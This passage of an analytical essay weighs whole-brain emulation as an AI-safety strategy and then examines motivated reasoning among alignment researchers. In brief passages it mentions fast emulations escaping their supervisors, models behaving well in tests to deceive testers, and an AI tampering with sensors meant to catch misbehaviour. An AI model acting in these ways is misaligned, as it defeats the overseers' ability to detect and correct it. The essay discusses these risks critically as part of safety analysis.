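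Researchers would then have to infer how each neuron behaves, including how much input makes it fire and how its connections change when the person learns. They would run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or simulated body, since people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. Finally, they would check the emulation against the original, for instance by training an animal before scanning it and testing whether the emulation remembered the training.

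The plan assumes that details below some level don't matter. Engineers can copy what a computer does by tracking its ones and zeros, without following the electric currents. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because its smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains are like turbulent water, Sandberg and Bostrom say, emulation may be infeasible. Most people at the workshop guessed that a model would need to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them.

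### Forty years with a worm's wiring map

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and they have since mapped about ten individual worms. Nobody has turned these maps into a faithful emulation. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way to food by smell. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the neurons, and its virtual worm can zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

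A wiring map shows how many connections there are between two neurons, but not how strong they are. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts, and eight connections are active at once. If each adds 2 millivolts, the total is 16 and the neuron fires. If each adds 1.8, the total is 14.4 and it does not, even though the map is the same. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that modellers also need the delay at each connection and the electrical properties of each cell.

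Some of the worm's signals don't travel through the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells. One team used light to activate neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often flowed differently from what would be predicted from the wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined several animals.

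Backers of emulation can reply that the worm projects lacked data, so they don't show that emulation is impossible. Tools for recording and controlling many neurons arrived late, and a squirming worm is hard to film. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. But the data gap is large even for worms. A network trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict brain activity about 20 seconds ahead, and predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

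### Flies, mice and people

Fruit flies have given the field its best results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection. The model was right about 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. That is a surprisingly good result for such a crude model, and it shows that wiring alone can explain quite a lot. But the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the brain's chemical signalling. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report.)

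In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body that another laboratory had built. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the result, a virtual fly that stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily check how much of the behavior came from the brain model. The fly also can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and an emulated mathematician with the same defect couldn't follow a proof.

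In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Within days, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined how these worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In some of the other videos, a trained program produced most of the behavior and the fly's wiring had little effect.

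Flies are also an easy case for emulation. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of their behavior, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. MIRI would want to copy a particular person's knowledge and conscience, which depend heavily on learning.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the mapped female fly brain, which has about 139,000. The table shows researchers' progress as of late 2025, with most figures taken from Zanichelli and colleagues.

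| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once in a living animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All | About half |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, corrections under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 (brain) | All | Part of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples, in patients |

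Brain mapping is getting cheaper very fast. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. New methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its size, make neighbouring neurons glow in different colours, and use AI to correct the tracing. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the same price per cubic millimetre a human map would cost about $300 billion.

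Recording living brains is harder than scanning dead ones, because scientists must capture activity as it happens, whereas a scan can take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They recommend using small animals to learn rules for inferring a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

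### Forecasts

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, if a model of the neurons' electrical activity is detailed enough. They thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning. Teams have since run networks of very simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, and the main shortage is now biological data. The Asimov Press essay, whose writer found emulation absurd in 2023, predicts the first human one "in the next few decades". Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, though even an optimistic estimate for mapping its wiring is five years.

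Advanced AI will probably arrive before brain emulation. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was about 2032. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A commenter on MIRI's update cited two prediction markets. Yudkowsky's implied that uploading was the most likely way for AGI to go well, while the other implied that uploading was very unlikely to arrive before AGI. Another commenter thought uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away.

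So emulation needs a halt too, but once the technology worked, nobody would have to wait 20 years for children to grow up. If emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they could do 20 years of thinking in about a week. But if computing power is scarce, the first emulations might well run slower than people, and at a tenth of normal speed the same work would take 200 years.

AI could also speed up emulation, as it already has with the mouse map. The commenter who cited the markets suggested that the last models built before a pause might help a great deal with uploading research. But if governments delay a pause to get more helpful models, they also get closer to dangerous ones. The same commenter argued for training emulation researchers now, because a pause might be too short to build a field from nothing.

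### Are the risks "far lower"?

Emulation would answer several of Millidge's objections to enhanced humans. Its makers could choose to emulate an adult with a long record of decency. They could pause the emulation, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. They could also run Soares's test of Bob, the would-be dictator, many times in situations that felt real to him. Bob might still suspect a test, but he couldn't learn from earlier ones because he wouldn't remember them.

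If an emulation is conscious, deleting it could be killing someone, and editing it until it behaves could be brainwashing. Millidge feared dystopia if society treated enhanced people this way. Early emulations might also be badly damaged copies of the volunteers.

Running an emulation faster creates other problems. If it runs a thousand times faster than its supervisors and they check on it once a week, it has about 19 years to think between checks. If they take an hour to answer a question, it waits the equivalent of six weeks. Humanity's long experience of how people behave doesn't include anyone who has lived like this. Copying is a danger too. Anyone who stole the file could make as many copies as their computers would run, and try to edit out whatever made the person refuse to help them.

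Sandberg and Bostrom also describe how emulation could take society by surprise. If scanning or modelling is the last problem to be solved, computers may already be powerful enough for researchers to go quite suddenly from emulating simple animals to emulating people. If computing power comes last, researchers will emulate increasingly complex animals first, and society will have time to prepare. Progress since 2008 looks more like the sudden case, because computing is ahead of the biology.

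A more basic difficulty with MIRI's plan is that a faithful emulation is no smarter than the person it copies, so copying today's best researchers wouldn't satisfy Soares and Yudkowsky. Running the copies faster would give them more time, but MIRI doubts that more time alone would help much. The emulations would therefore have to be altered to make them better thinkers.

An emulation's makers would then be changing a network they don't understand, hoping to improve its judgement without changing its motives. They could work in small steps and discard bad results, as AI developers do. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* imagines emulations gradually becoming "enormous superintelligent human-derived minds". MIRI's modest biological enhancement would stop long before that point. Only a rule would keep emulations from reaching it, and somebody would have to enforce that rule against anyone with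 a copy and a large computer.

An unaltered emulation running at normal speed on a guarded machine is probably much safer than a new superintelligence. The risk rises with each change that makes the emulation more useful for alignment, and MIRI doesn't specify in its footnotes which changes "far lower" covers.

### Helping brain-inspired AI

The same commenter on *We have to Upgrade* gives the main objection to starting now, which is that researchers might work out how parts of the brain process information before they can copy a whole person, and AI companies could build AGI from those parts. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this possibility. If scientists could run the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently, the result might work as a general learning system.

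They also reply to this objection in their paper. To emulate a brain, researchers need to know its parts and how each part responds, but not why the whole is intelligent. In principle they could copy a mathematician's brain without learning how it does mathematics. A defender can add that AI companies are making fast progress without brain maps, so neuroscience may not help them much.

The worm makes that reply less convincing. A map isn't enough, so researchers will need to discover how to calculate a neuron's behavior from its structure, and how its connections change with experience. A company trying to build brain-inspired AI would want a general rule for how brains learn. So researchers may not be able to make an emulation that learns without discovering something that would also help build AGI.

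The commenter suggests trying emulation with the help of early AGI. This avoids the worry about reaching AGI first, but people would have to trust that AGI with a model of a human mind. For that, prosaic alignment would need to have worked well enough, which pessimists doubt. A halt could also reduce the danger if it covered brain-inspired AI, but inspectors might then struggle to tell an emulation laboratory, with its huge computers and brain-like learning programs, from a forbidden AI project.

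### The five tests

One requirement is that good behavior last as a mind becomes more capable. A faithful copy of a human brain starts well on this requirement because its motives come from a real person, but the evidence that it will keep behaving well gets weaker as its makers speed it up or alter it.

Emulation is easier than superintelligence to get right through trial and error. Researchers can start with flies and mice, and a failed human emulation is more likely to be confused than to try to seize power. But researchers would still have to get it right the first time a group of fast emulations was able to escape its supervisors. If the emulations then designed a superintelligence, that would also have to work on the first try.

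Pessimists object when AI companies run a mind they can't explain, and an emulation laboratory would do the same. Sandberg and Bostrom present "Little need for whole-system understanding", the heading of one of their sections, as an advantage of emulation, though they think some understanding is necessary, mostly of how the parts work. The best defence is that a copy of a kind person should be kind even if nobody can explain why, but this relies on the copy being accurate.

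So it is important that people can check the copy. MIRI is right that the goal is clearer than "make an AI that is good", because there is an original to compare with. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for success, and warn that predicting brain activity is not a sufficient test. With current methods the original would also be dead, so the comparison would have to use tests and recordings from before the scan.

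Suppose a small error changes one decision in 10,000, and researchers have records of how the person made 1,000 decisions. Even if they could spot the error whenever it mattered, the chance that it wouldn't show up in any of the 1,000 is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 90 percent.

A change in the person's conscience might be that rare in ordinary life and still matter enormously once the emulation had power. Pessimists raise the same objection to testing AI, though there is more reason to expect good behavior in new situations from an accurate emulation than from an AI that has only passed its tests.

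Brain emulation would not arrive in time without a halt to AI development, and research on it may also speed up dangerous AI. Someone who rejects interpretability research because it helps AI companies would need to show that brain research helps them less.

### What the backers have asked

Brain emulation researchers have examined their own plan critically. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that anyone proposing an unbuilt technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that could disprove them, and they do this for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten measures and found none that did well on all of them. Few alignment proposals, prosaic or otherwise, come with such a clear account of what is missing.

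But these questions are about whether emulation would work. The 2007 workshop avoided the social effects and ethics of emulation, and the 2025 report also leaves them out, along with whether a person's personality would survive. According to the Asimov Press essay, its author first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks from AI, and is now less certain that it would make AI share our values.

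MIRI's leaders recommend emulation for the sake of safety, so they most need to answer the questions the scientists left out. The 2024 footnotes express more confidence about the risks than Soares did in his essay on the three obstacles, but they don't cover who would control the copies, how fast the copies could run or how far anyone could alter them. MIRI would be much harsher on an AI company that dealt with its main safety questions in a footnote.

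## Whether motives or training explain the difference

Critics say alignment pessimists apply uneven standards. Psychologists have tested several kinds of experts for this and found it in journal referees, parapsychologists and the people who debunk parapsychologists. Chess masters have a related weakness, which can arise even when all they want is to win.

### The same methods with different results

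For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a fake paper to 75 referees of a journal of behaviorist psychology. Behaviorists believed that rewarding children for an activity doesn't spoil their interest in it, and a rival group of psychologists believed it does. The paper described an experiment in which children won toys for solving puzzles. Every referee got the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney varied the results. Some referees read that the rewarded children stayed interested, some read that they lost interest, and others got mixed results or none.

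Mahoney received 67 reviews. Referees who read the result they presumably wanted rated the methods 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who read the unwelcome result rated the same methods 2.4 on average and were much more likely to want the paper rejected.

Because of a typing error, the paper used in the experiment described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees given the welcome result noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 given the unwelcome result. Critics similarly accuse pessimists of finding fewer flaws in their own plans because they don't look as hard.

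These groups are small, and another part of the data doesn't fit the pattern. When the results were mixed, 7 of 13 referees spotted the error in a paper whose discussion favoured behaviorism, but only 4 of 14 spotted it when the discussion went against behaviorism. Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them.

Later experiments used more people but tested a slightly different bias, a preference for studies that find an effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises one by Emerson and colleagues, who gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper. The reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and rated the methods in the other version more highly. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, describes a weaker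 effect among 127 reviewers for a psychology conference. They rated the positive version of a 300-word abstract about 1 point out of 10 higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Those reviewers may have been unusually alert to the problem. The bias seems real, but its size varies a lot.

### Believers and sceptics

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) tested people on both sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about a third replied. Each respondent judged a made-up report of a telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the report's result and the quality of its methods, such as how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver.

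Both groups judged a study to be better when its result agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics did this slightly more than the parapsychologists, though that difference could be due to chance. In a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students, Koehler found that the effect was larger in people with stronger beliefs. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman similarly found that their 94 participants rated a study's methods more highly if they had correctly predicted its outcome.

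Most scientists would say that Koehler's sceptics are right about telepathy, so people can evidently judge evidence unevenly in favour of a true belief as well as a false one.

### When to stop looking

People can also favour a conclusion by choosing how long to look for evidence. Decision Science News describes a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which volunteers judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. The volunteers wanted more evidence before accepting a conclusion they didn't like.

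Yudkowsky warned his own readers about this in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*. He points out that people in real life choose what evidence to gather and when to stop looking. Someone buying a house, for example, decides which one to view next and when they have seen enough. They could judge each house fairly and still end up with the one they wanted all along, just by stopping after it.

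Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a reasonable-looking case for them. This bias should therefore be strongest where there are few hard facts to contradict the conclusion people want. That is true of a plan nobody has tried, and of any prediction about superintelligence, whether gloomy or cheerful.

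### When unequal doubt is reasonable

A sceptic could defend doubting a study because of its result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. Suppose 80 percent of telepathy studies are sound and always get the right answer. The other 20 percent are flawed and report telepathy half the time, whether or not it exists. A sceptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance that telepathy is real. Before seeing a study, the sceptic should expect a sound report of telepathy with probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and a flawed one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a study then reports telepathy, the chance that it is sound is

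0.008 / (0.008 + 0.1) = 7 percent.

A believer who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that telepathy is real should do the same sum and get

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.1) = 88 percent.

Both have reasoned correctly, and they would give the same paper very different marks. Koehler's results therefore don't prove that either group was irrational.

But Bayes' rule also requires the sceptic to raise their estimate after each report. The probability of a report is 0.9 if telepathy is real and 0.1 if it isn't, so a report is nine times as likely if telepathy is real. The sceptic's 1 percent should rise to 8 percent after one report, 45 percent after a second and 88 percent after a third, if the studies don't share the same flaws. Someone who dismisses each report as probably flawed and goes back to 1 percent every time isn't following the rule.

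Mahoney's referees are harder to defend this way, because the error about the eight children was there whatever the results were. A busy referee might sensibly spend more time on a surprising paper, but would then find more errors partly because of the extra time, so the longer list wouldn't prove that the paper was worse. The same applies to someone who has studied the flaws of prosaic alignment for 20 years and those of brain emulation for an afternoon.

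Some experimenters have tried to separate what people expect from what they want. In one study, people judged a scientific explanation more harshly if they found it morally offensive, even after the experimenters controlled for how likely people had thought it was, so Bayes' rule can't justify the extra harshness. Offering them money for accuracy didn't reduce this bias.

Pessimists can also use Bayes' rule to answer Carlsmith's complaint that they count a model's bad behavior as evidence but not its good behavior. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests and an aligned one never does. One bad result would prove the model is misaligned, but one good result would be very weak evidence that it is aligned, because a misaligned model also behaves well in 99 percent of tests.

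Good test results should still raise a pessimist's confidence. A pessimist who starts with a 5 percent chance that the model is aligned should reach 13 percent after 100 good tests and 89 percent after 500, if a misaligned model has an independent 1 percent chance of failing each test. Many pessimists reply that the model may be behaving well on purpose to deceive its testers, in which case more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence. They may be right, but they then need evidence about how likely such deception is, beyond their low starting estimate.

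### The move that comes to mind first

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet review experiments they published in 2008 on chess players who missed a good solution because they already had one. "Einstellung" is German for a mental set, a fixed way of approaching a problem. The researchers showed strong players a position where they could force checkmate with either a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one.

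All the players quickly saw the famous sequence, and then said they were looking for a shorter solution. Half of the International Masters found it, compared with 18 percent of the Masters, one grade weaker, and none of the Candidate Masters, a grade below that. When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked, all of these players found the short solution.

The researchers repeated the experiment with new players and tracked their eyes. Candidate Masters who said they were searching for alternatives sincerely believed they were considering the whole board, but they kept looking at the squares in the solution they already had.

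Ordinary people also stick with a familiar method when they need a different one. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a classic experiment in which people solved several water-jug puzzles by the same long method. When they then got a puzzle that needed a simpler method, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who hadn't practised the long one. In chess, a familiar solution made players perform about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The best players were the least affected, though, so expertise doesn't simply make people rigid.

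Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 expert and 17 novice chess players. Eight people in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best, and no expert chose it when it was a blunder. Experts can therefore drop a familiar idea if they can see that it fails.

A chess player can see within three minutes whether a familiar method was the right choice, but an alignment researcher may have to wait ten years. These experiments therefore suggest that researchers could stay attached to one for a long time without knowing it, but don't show that they do. Choosing a career is also very different from choosing a move, because friends, rivals and funders have time to object.

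### Whether pessimists bet on their own skills

If the instrument effect explains the long shots, people should favour the plans that need their own skills. Several cases fit this prediction. MIRI hired mathematicians and spent years on mathematics. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist who specialises in software verification, co-wrote the main paper on guaranteed safe AI. Many people who know how to train neural networks think alignment is mostly a matter of training them properly.

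But people also learn the skills they think the world needs, so a match between skills and plans doesn't show which came first. People who change fields are better evidence. Benson-Tilsen helped invent logical induction but now works on genomes and stem cells. If his skills had determined his plans, he would have stayed with logic. The instrument effect also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares favour a biotechnology in which they say they are not experts.

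A looser version of the theory fits the pessimists better. Perhaps clever people who spend their lives solving intellectual puzzles tend to think the world needs more cleverness. Wentworth wants recruits with roughly the ability of a physicist with a doctorate, while MIRI wants people who surpass Einstein. But AI companies also think the world needs more intelligence, and they plan to get it from machines. If the theory fits both groups, it can't explain how the pessimists differ.

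Ignorance of other fields might explain more of the difference than skill does. People know the flaws of their own field in detail because they run into them every week, while a plan in someone else's field can seem to have fewer problems. This would account for MIRI losing hope in its own mathematics while becoming more hopeful about biology. It also fits the fact that the longest lists of problems with emulation came from people who study brains, and that the fullest account of how enhancement could backfire came from Benson-Tilsen, not from MIRI. This is only a guess, but it suggests that asking the specialists before recommending their plan would be an easy remedy.

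### Whether they let go of failed bets

MIRI has publicly given up on both its secret software project and its mathematical programme. This is evidence against motivated reasoning, which should make people cling to their favourite ideas even after they fail.

In the comments on the 2021 discussion, another reader told Adam Shimi that they trusted people more for admitting past mistakes, and that MIRI might deserve credit for this. Shimi gave MIRI some credit for changing its mind, but less because it had been slow to do so. He said that many prosaic alignment researchers had changed their minds several times, whereas MIRI seemed to do so only "when forced by tremendous pressure". He added that learning more about MIRI's internal debates might change his mind completely.

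The record doesn't support Shimi very well. MIRI gave up on its software project after three years. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's biggest institutional critic, had renewed its funding the year before, so it wasn't forcing MIRI to stop. MIRI seems to have stopped because of a lack of results, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Shimi has a better case on the mathematical programme, which ran for about 11 years, though MIRI had made it a lower priority well before the end.

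However, MIRI's reversals were all about its own work, and its low opinion of everyone else's stayed much the same. A motivated reasoner at MIRI might be protecting a reputation for having seen the danger first, rather than any particular plan. Such a person would readily accept bad news about any plan, including their own, but would be slow to accept good news about mainstream AI. MIRI's response to GPT-4 fits this fairly well, but it would also fit someone who had correctly judged that the good news wasn't very important.

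It's also unclear what a pessimist would want to believe. Hardly anyone hopes that AI will kill their family, but people may enjoy being right, or belonging to a small group that understands something others don't, even if it's something terrible.

Shimi denied that he was accusing Yudkowsky of adopting pessimism to save face. His objection was that Yudkowsky told people everything was doomed without giving them specific criticism, which he thought was partly because Yudkowsky had believed for years that MIRI's approach was the only real one. The other reader replied that everyone's views look suspiciously flattering to their own efforts, and that people who expect alignment to be easy have skills, jobs and contacts in the AI industry that would be worth less if they were wrong. Shimi called this a very good point, but still thought it applied more to MIRI.

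### Wentworth and the easy problems

Wentworth thinks mainstream researchers are the biased ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two graduates new to the field. Alice tries to find a way to make an AI report what it really knows, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge. He produces some small results and keeps his funding. Over the years, the field fills up with people like Bob. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, and Wentworth admits it could happen even if Bob's problem were the right one.

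Wentworth also has a theory about how researchers come to avoid the hard problems. In his example, Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors meant to catch it misbehaving. She thinks for a few seconds about how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the choice by telling herself, for instance, that an easier version of the problem is still useful or that future AIs will solve the hard part. Wentworth says that if someone argues her out of one rationalisation, she will soon find another.

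That makes his theory very hard to test. A researcher with good reasons for starting on an easier problem would behave just as Carol does and might give the same reasons. Wentworth has decided in advance that such a defence is a symptom, and he asks anyone who disagrees to argue the point under other essays.

He recommends recruiting physicists because they immediately see "footholds" in the hard problems. But Bob also feels he is making progress. The physicists may have found real footholds, or the problem may remind them of something they already know how to solve, as the chess position did, and the only way to tell is to see where the footholds lead.

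John Wentworth's own plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, then find a good goal among them and direct the AI's planning toward it. The plan relies on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learn similar concepts. If an AI has roughly the same concept of a tree as people do, it may also have a usable concept of what people want.

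In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theorems, then criticised his project's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They thought some of his main claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed with this criticism, and said that in one place he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much. Soares also studied Wentworth's work and found its technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", though he liked Wentworth's ambition to solve the whole problem. So at least one leading pessimist was willing to judge another pessimist's long-shot plan harshly.

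Wentworth was frank about falling behind, writing in 2024 that he and a colleague would have to be three or four times as productive to feel basically on track. They had decided to build a product so that users could show them whether the theory worked, which is a sensible way to get the kind of evidence he calls for in his essay.

Wentworth's account of the field makes it easy to excuse his own slow progress. If quick results suggest that Bob has chosen an easy problem, and slow progress is expected on a hard one, then Bob's successes count against him while Wentworth's delays don't. Wentworth doesn't state such a rule, and he does count delays against himself, but someone who accepted his essay could easily start to apply it.

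Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised. He was flattered, but unhappy to see it drawn into what he called "an alignment culture war". He thought it silly to dismiss all mainstream work, and listed research he valued on identifying the concepts inside networks, on debate, and on demonstrations that influence policy. He thinks mathematical theory is neglected and might be crucial, but says it might also arrive too late, or never work, in a world where prosaic methods succeed.

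He passed on advice from Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream approach. Shai said people with his views have to show they are right, or do better, because "it's very easy to get caught up in philosophically beautiful ideas". Mainstream researchers at least find things in real networks. He warned theorists not to settle into being the outsider who says interesting things but never gets anywhere.

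Another participant found this unhelpful. They asked what someone should do if they can see specific reasons why mainstream alignment will fail, have explained them to dozens or hundreds of newcomers, and have watched almost everyone carry on regardless. The participant was confident that most researchers didn't understand these problems, based partly on talking to researchers and partly on the research those people chose to do. The conversations are good evidence, but the choice of research is weaker evidence because someone could understand a problem and disagree about how to approach it.

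### Accusations against AI companies

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes a more detailed accusation in *What just happened?*. He says alignment researchers began to justify projects by their likely effects on the world. Almost any project looks helpful in some possible future. Inside AI companies, he writes, this led to "extremely motivated reasoning", which helped people deceive themselves as well as others.

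Ngo's example is the argument about "overhangs", in which some researchers claimed that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a dangerous jump later. According to Ngo, people picked whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit the overall pace, but other people were speeding up the other parts for the same reason. He also recalls a colleague describing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as alignment work because looking things up would make it more honest. OpenAI later built ChatGPT partly on the same code.

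This is a stronger case than Wentworth's story about Carol, because readers can check whether the arguments contradict one another. Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He found that he had once downvoted a post by Shimi, probably because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He also has a favourite approach of his own now, agent foundations.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher says the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. If that is accurate, the company's uneven scrutiny favoured the optimists.

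The same article quotes researchers who worry about bias in the other direction. They compare research on scheming AIs to research on ape language 50 years ago, and warn that people who fear AI may read too much into any behavior that looks rebellious. Most of the relevant papers come from a small, close-knit group. These critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen writes that he sometimes doubts the sincerity of critics of enhancement who say that more intelligent humans would only build dangerous AI sooner. He argues that if they really believed society turns extra brainpower into disaster, they ought to spend all their time finding out why and fixing it, and most of them don't.

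This is unfair to the critics. Someone can sincerely think a new road will cause accidents without devoting their life to road safety. Many critics also work on regulation to try to change how society handles AI. Benson-Tilsen evidently thought the objection deserved a serious answer, because he later wrote an essay about it.

Another argument in the same essay should worry him more. When critics say that clever people will end up building AI, or that the world needs wisdom more than intelligence, he replies that these are hard problems too, and that solving them may take more brainpower. He may well be right each time. But he could say this about nearly any harm enhancement might do, so the reply can't help him find out whether the harm outweighs the benefit. An AI company could just as easily say that more AI will solve whatever problems AI causes.

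Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks nearly everyone in this debate is too confident. He says people should be very suspicious of themselves when they conclude that equally expert opponents are just being foolish. A reader objected that people sometimes understand every side of an argument and see where one goes wrong. Herd agreed that this happens, but thought people believe it about themselves far too often.

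He also thinks that people pick up a lot of bias from those they respect. If ten pessimists all rely on Yudkowsky's judgement, their agreement isn't ten separate pieces of evidence. The same is true of agreement among ten engineers who eat lunch together at OpenAI. Another reader noted that experts' estimates of the chance of disaster range from 1 to 99 percent. Herd concludes that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so researchers should work as hard as they can on aligning current AI and argue for slowing AI development.

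### What researchers say about one another

A good survey would ask alignment researchers to rate their own plans and other people's on the same scale. A better one would use Mahoney's method. The organisers would write a research proposal with a deliberate flaw, label it interpretability in half the copies and agent foundations in the rest, and count how many pessimists and optimists spotted the flaw in each version.

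*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is a rough substitute. It reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were most excited about interpretability, tests of what models can do, and governance. When they were asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, the most common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views, and encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies.

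These answers suggest that many people in the field think less of theory than Wentworth does, but they don't show who is biased. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and warns readers not to treat the results as a scientific survey. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, and none of the several people the interviewer had approached there was available to respond.

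### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

If Yudkowsky were shown to dislike prosaic alignment because he didn't invent it, readers should trust his verdicts less, but it wouldn't follow that prosaic alignment works. Similarly, Koehler's sceptics marked down studies that disagreed with them, but there is still no good evidence for telepathy.

Suppose a reader thinks a plan has an even chance of being doomed. If an impartial expert who condemns 95 percent of doomed plans and 20 percent of good ones condemns this plan, the chance that it is doomed rises to 83 percent. If the expert is biased, and condemns 95 percent of doomed plans but also 80 percent of good ones, the chance rises only to 54 percent. The bias makes the verdict nearly worthless, but the verdict still counts slightly against the plan.

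An author's motives matter most when readers have only the author's verdict to go on. Wentworth gives no argument in his essay that most of the field avoids the hard problems, so a reader who doesn't follow his references has to rely on his judgement, and his motives are relevant. Soares gives reasons for his three obstacles, and readers can check those reasons whatever his motives were. For example, they can check whether interpretability research helps build more powerful AI, or whether regulators could tell a good alignment plan from a bad one.
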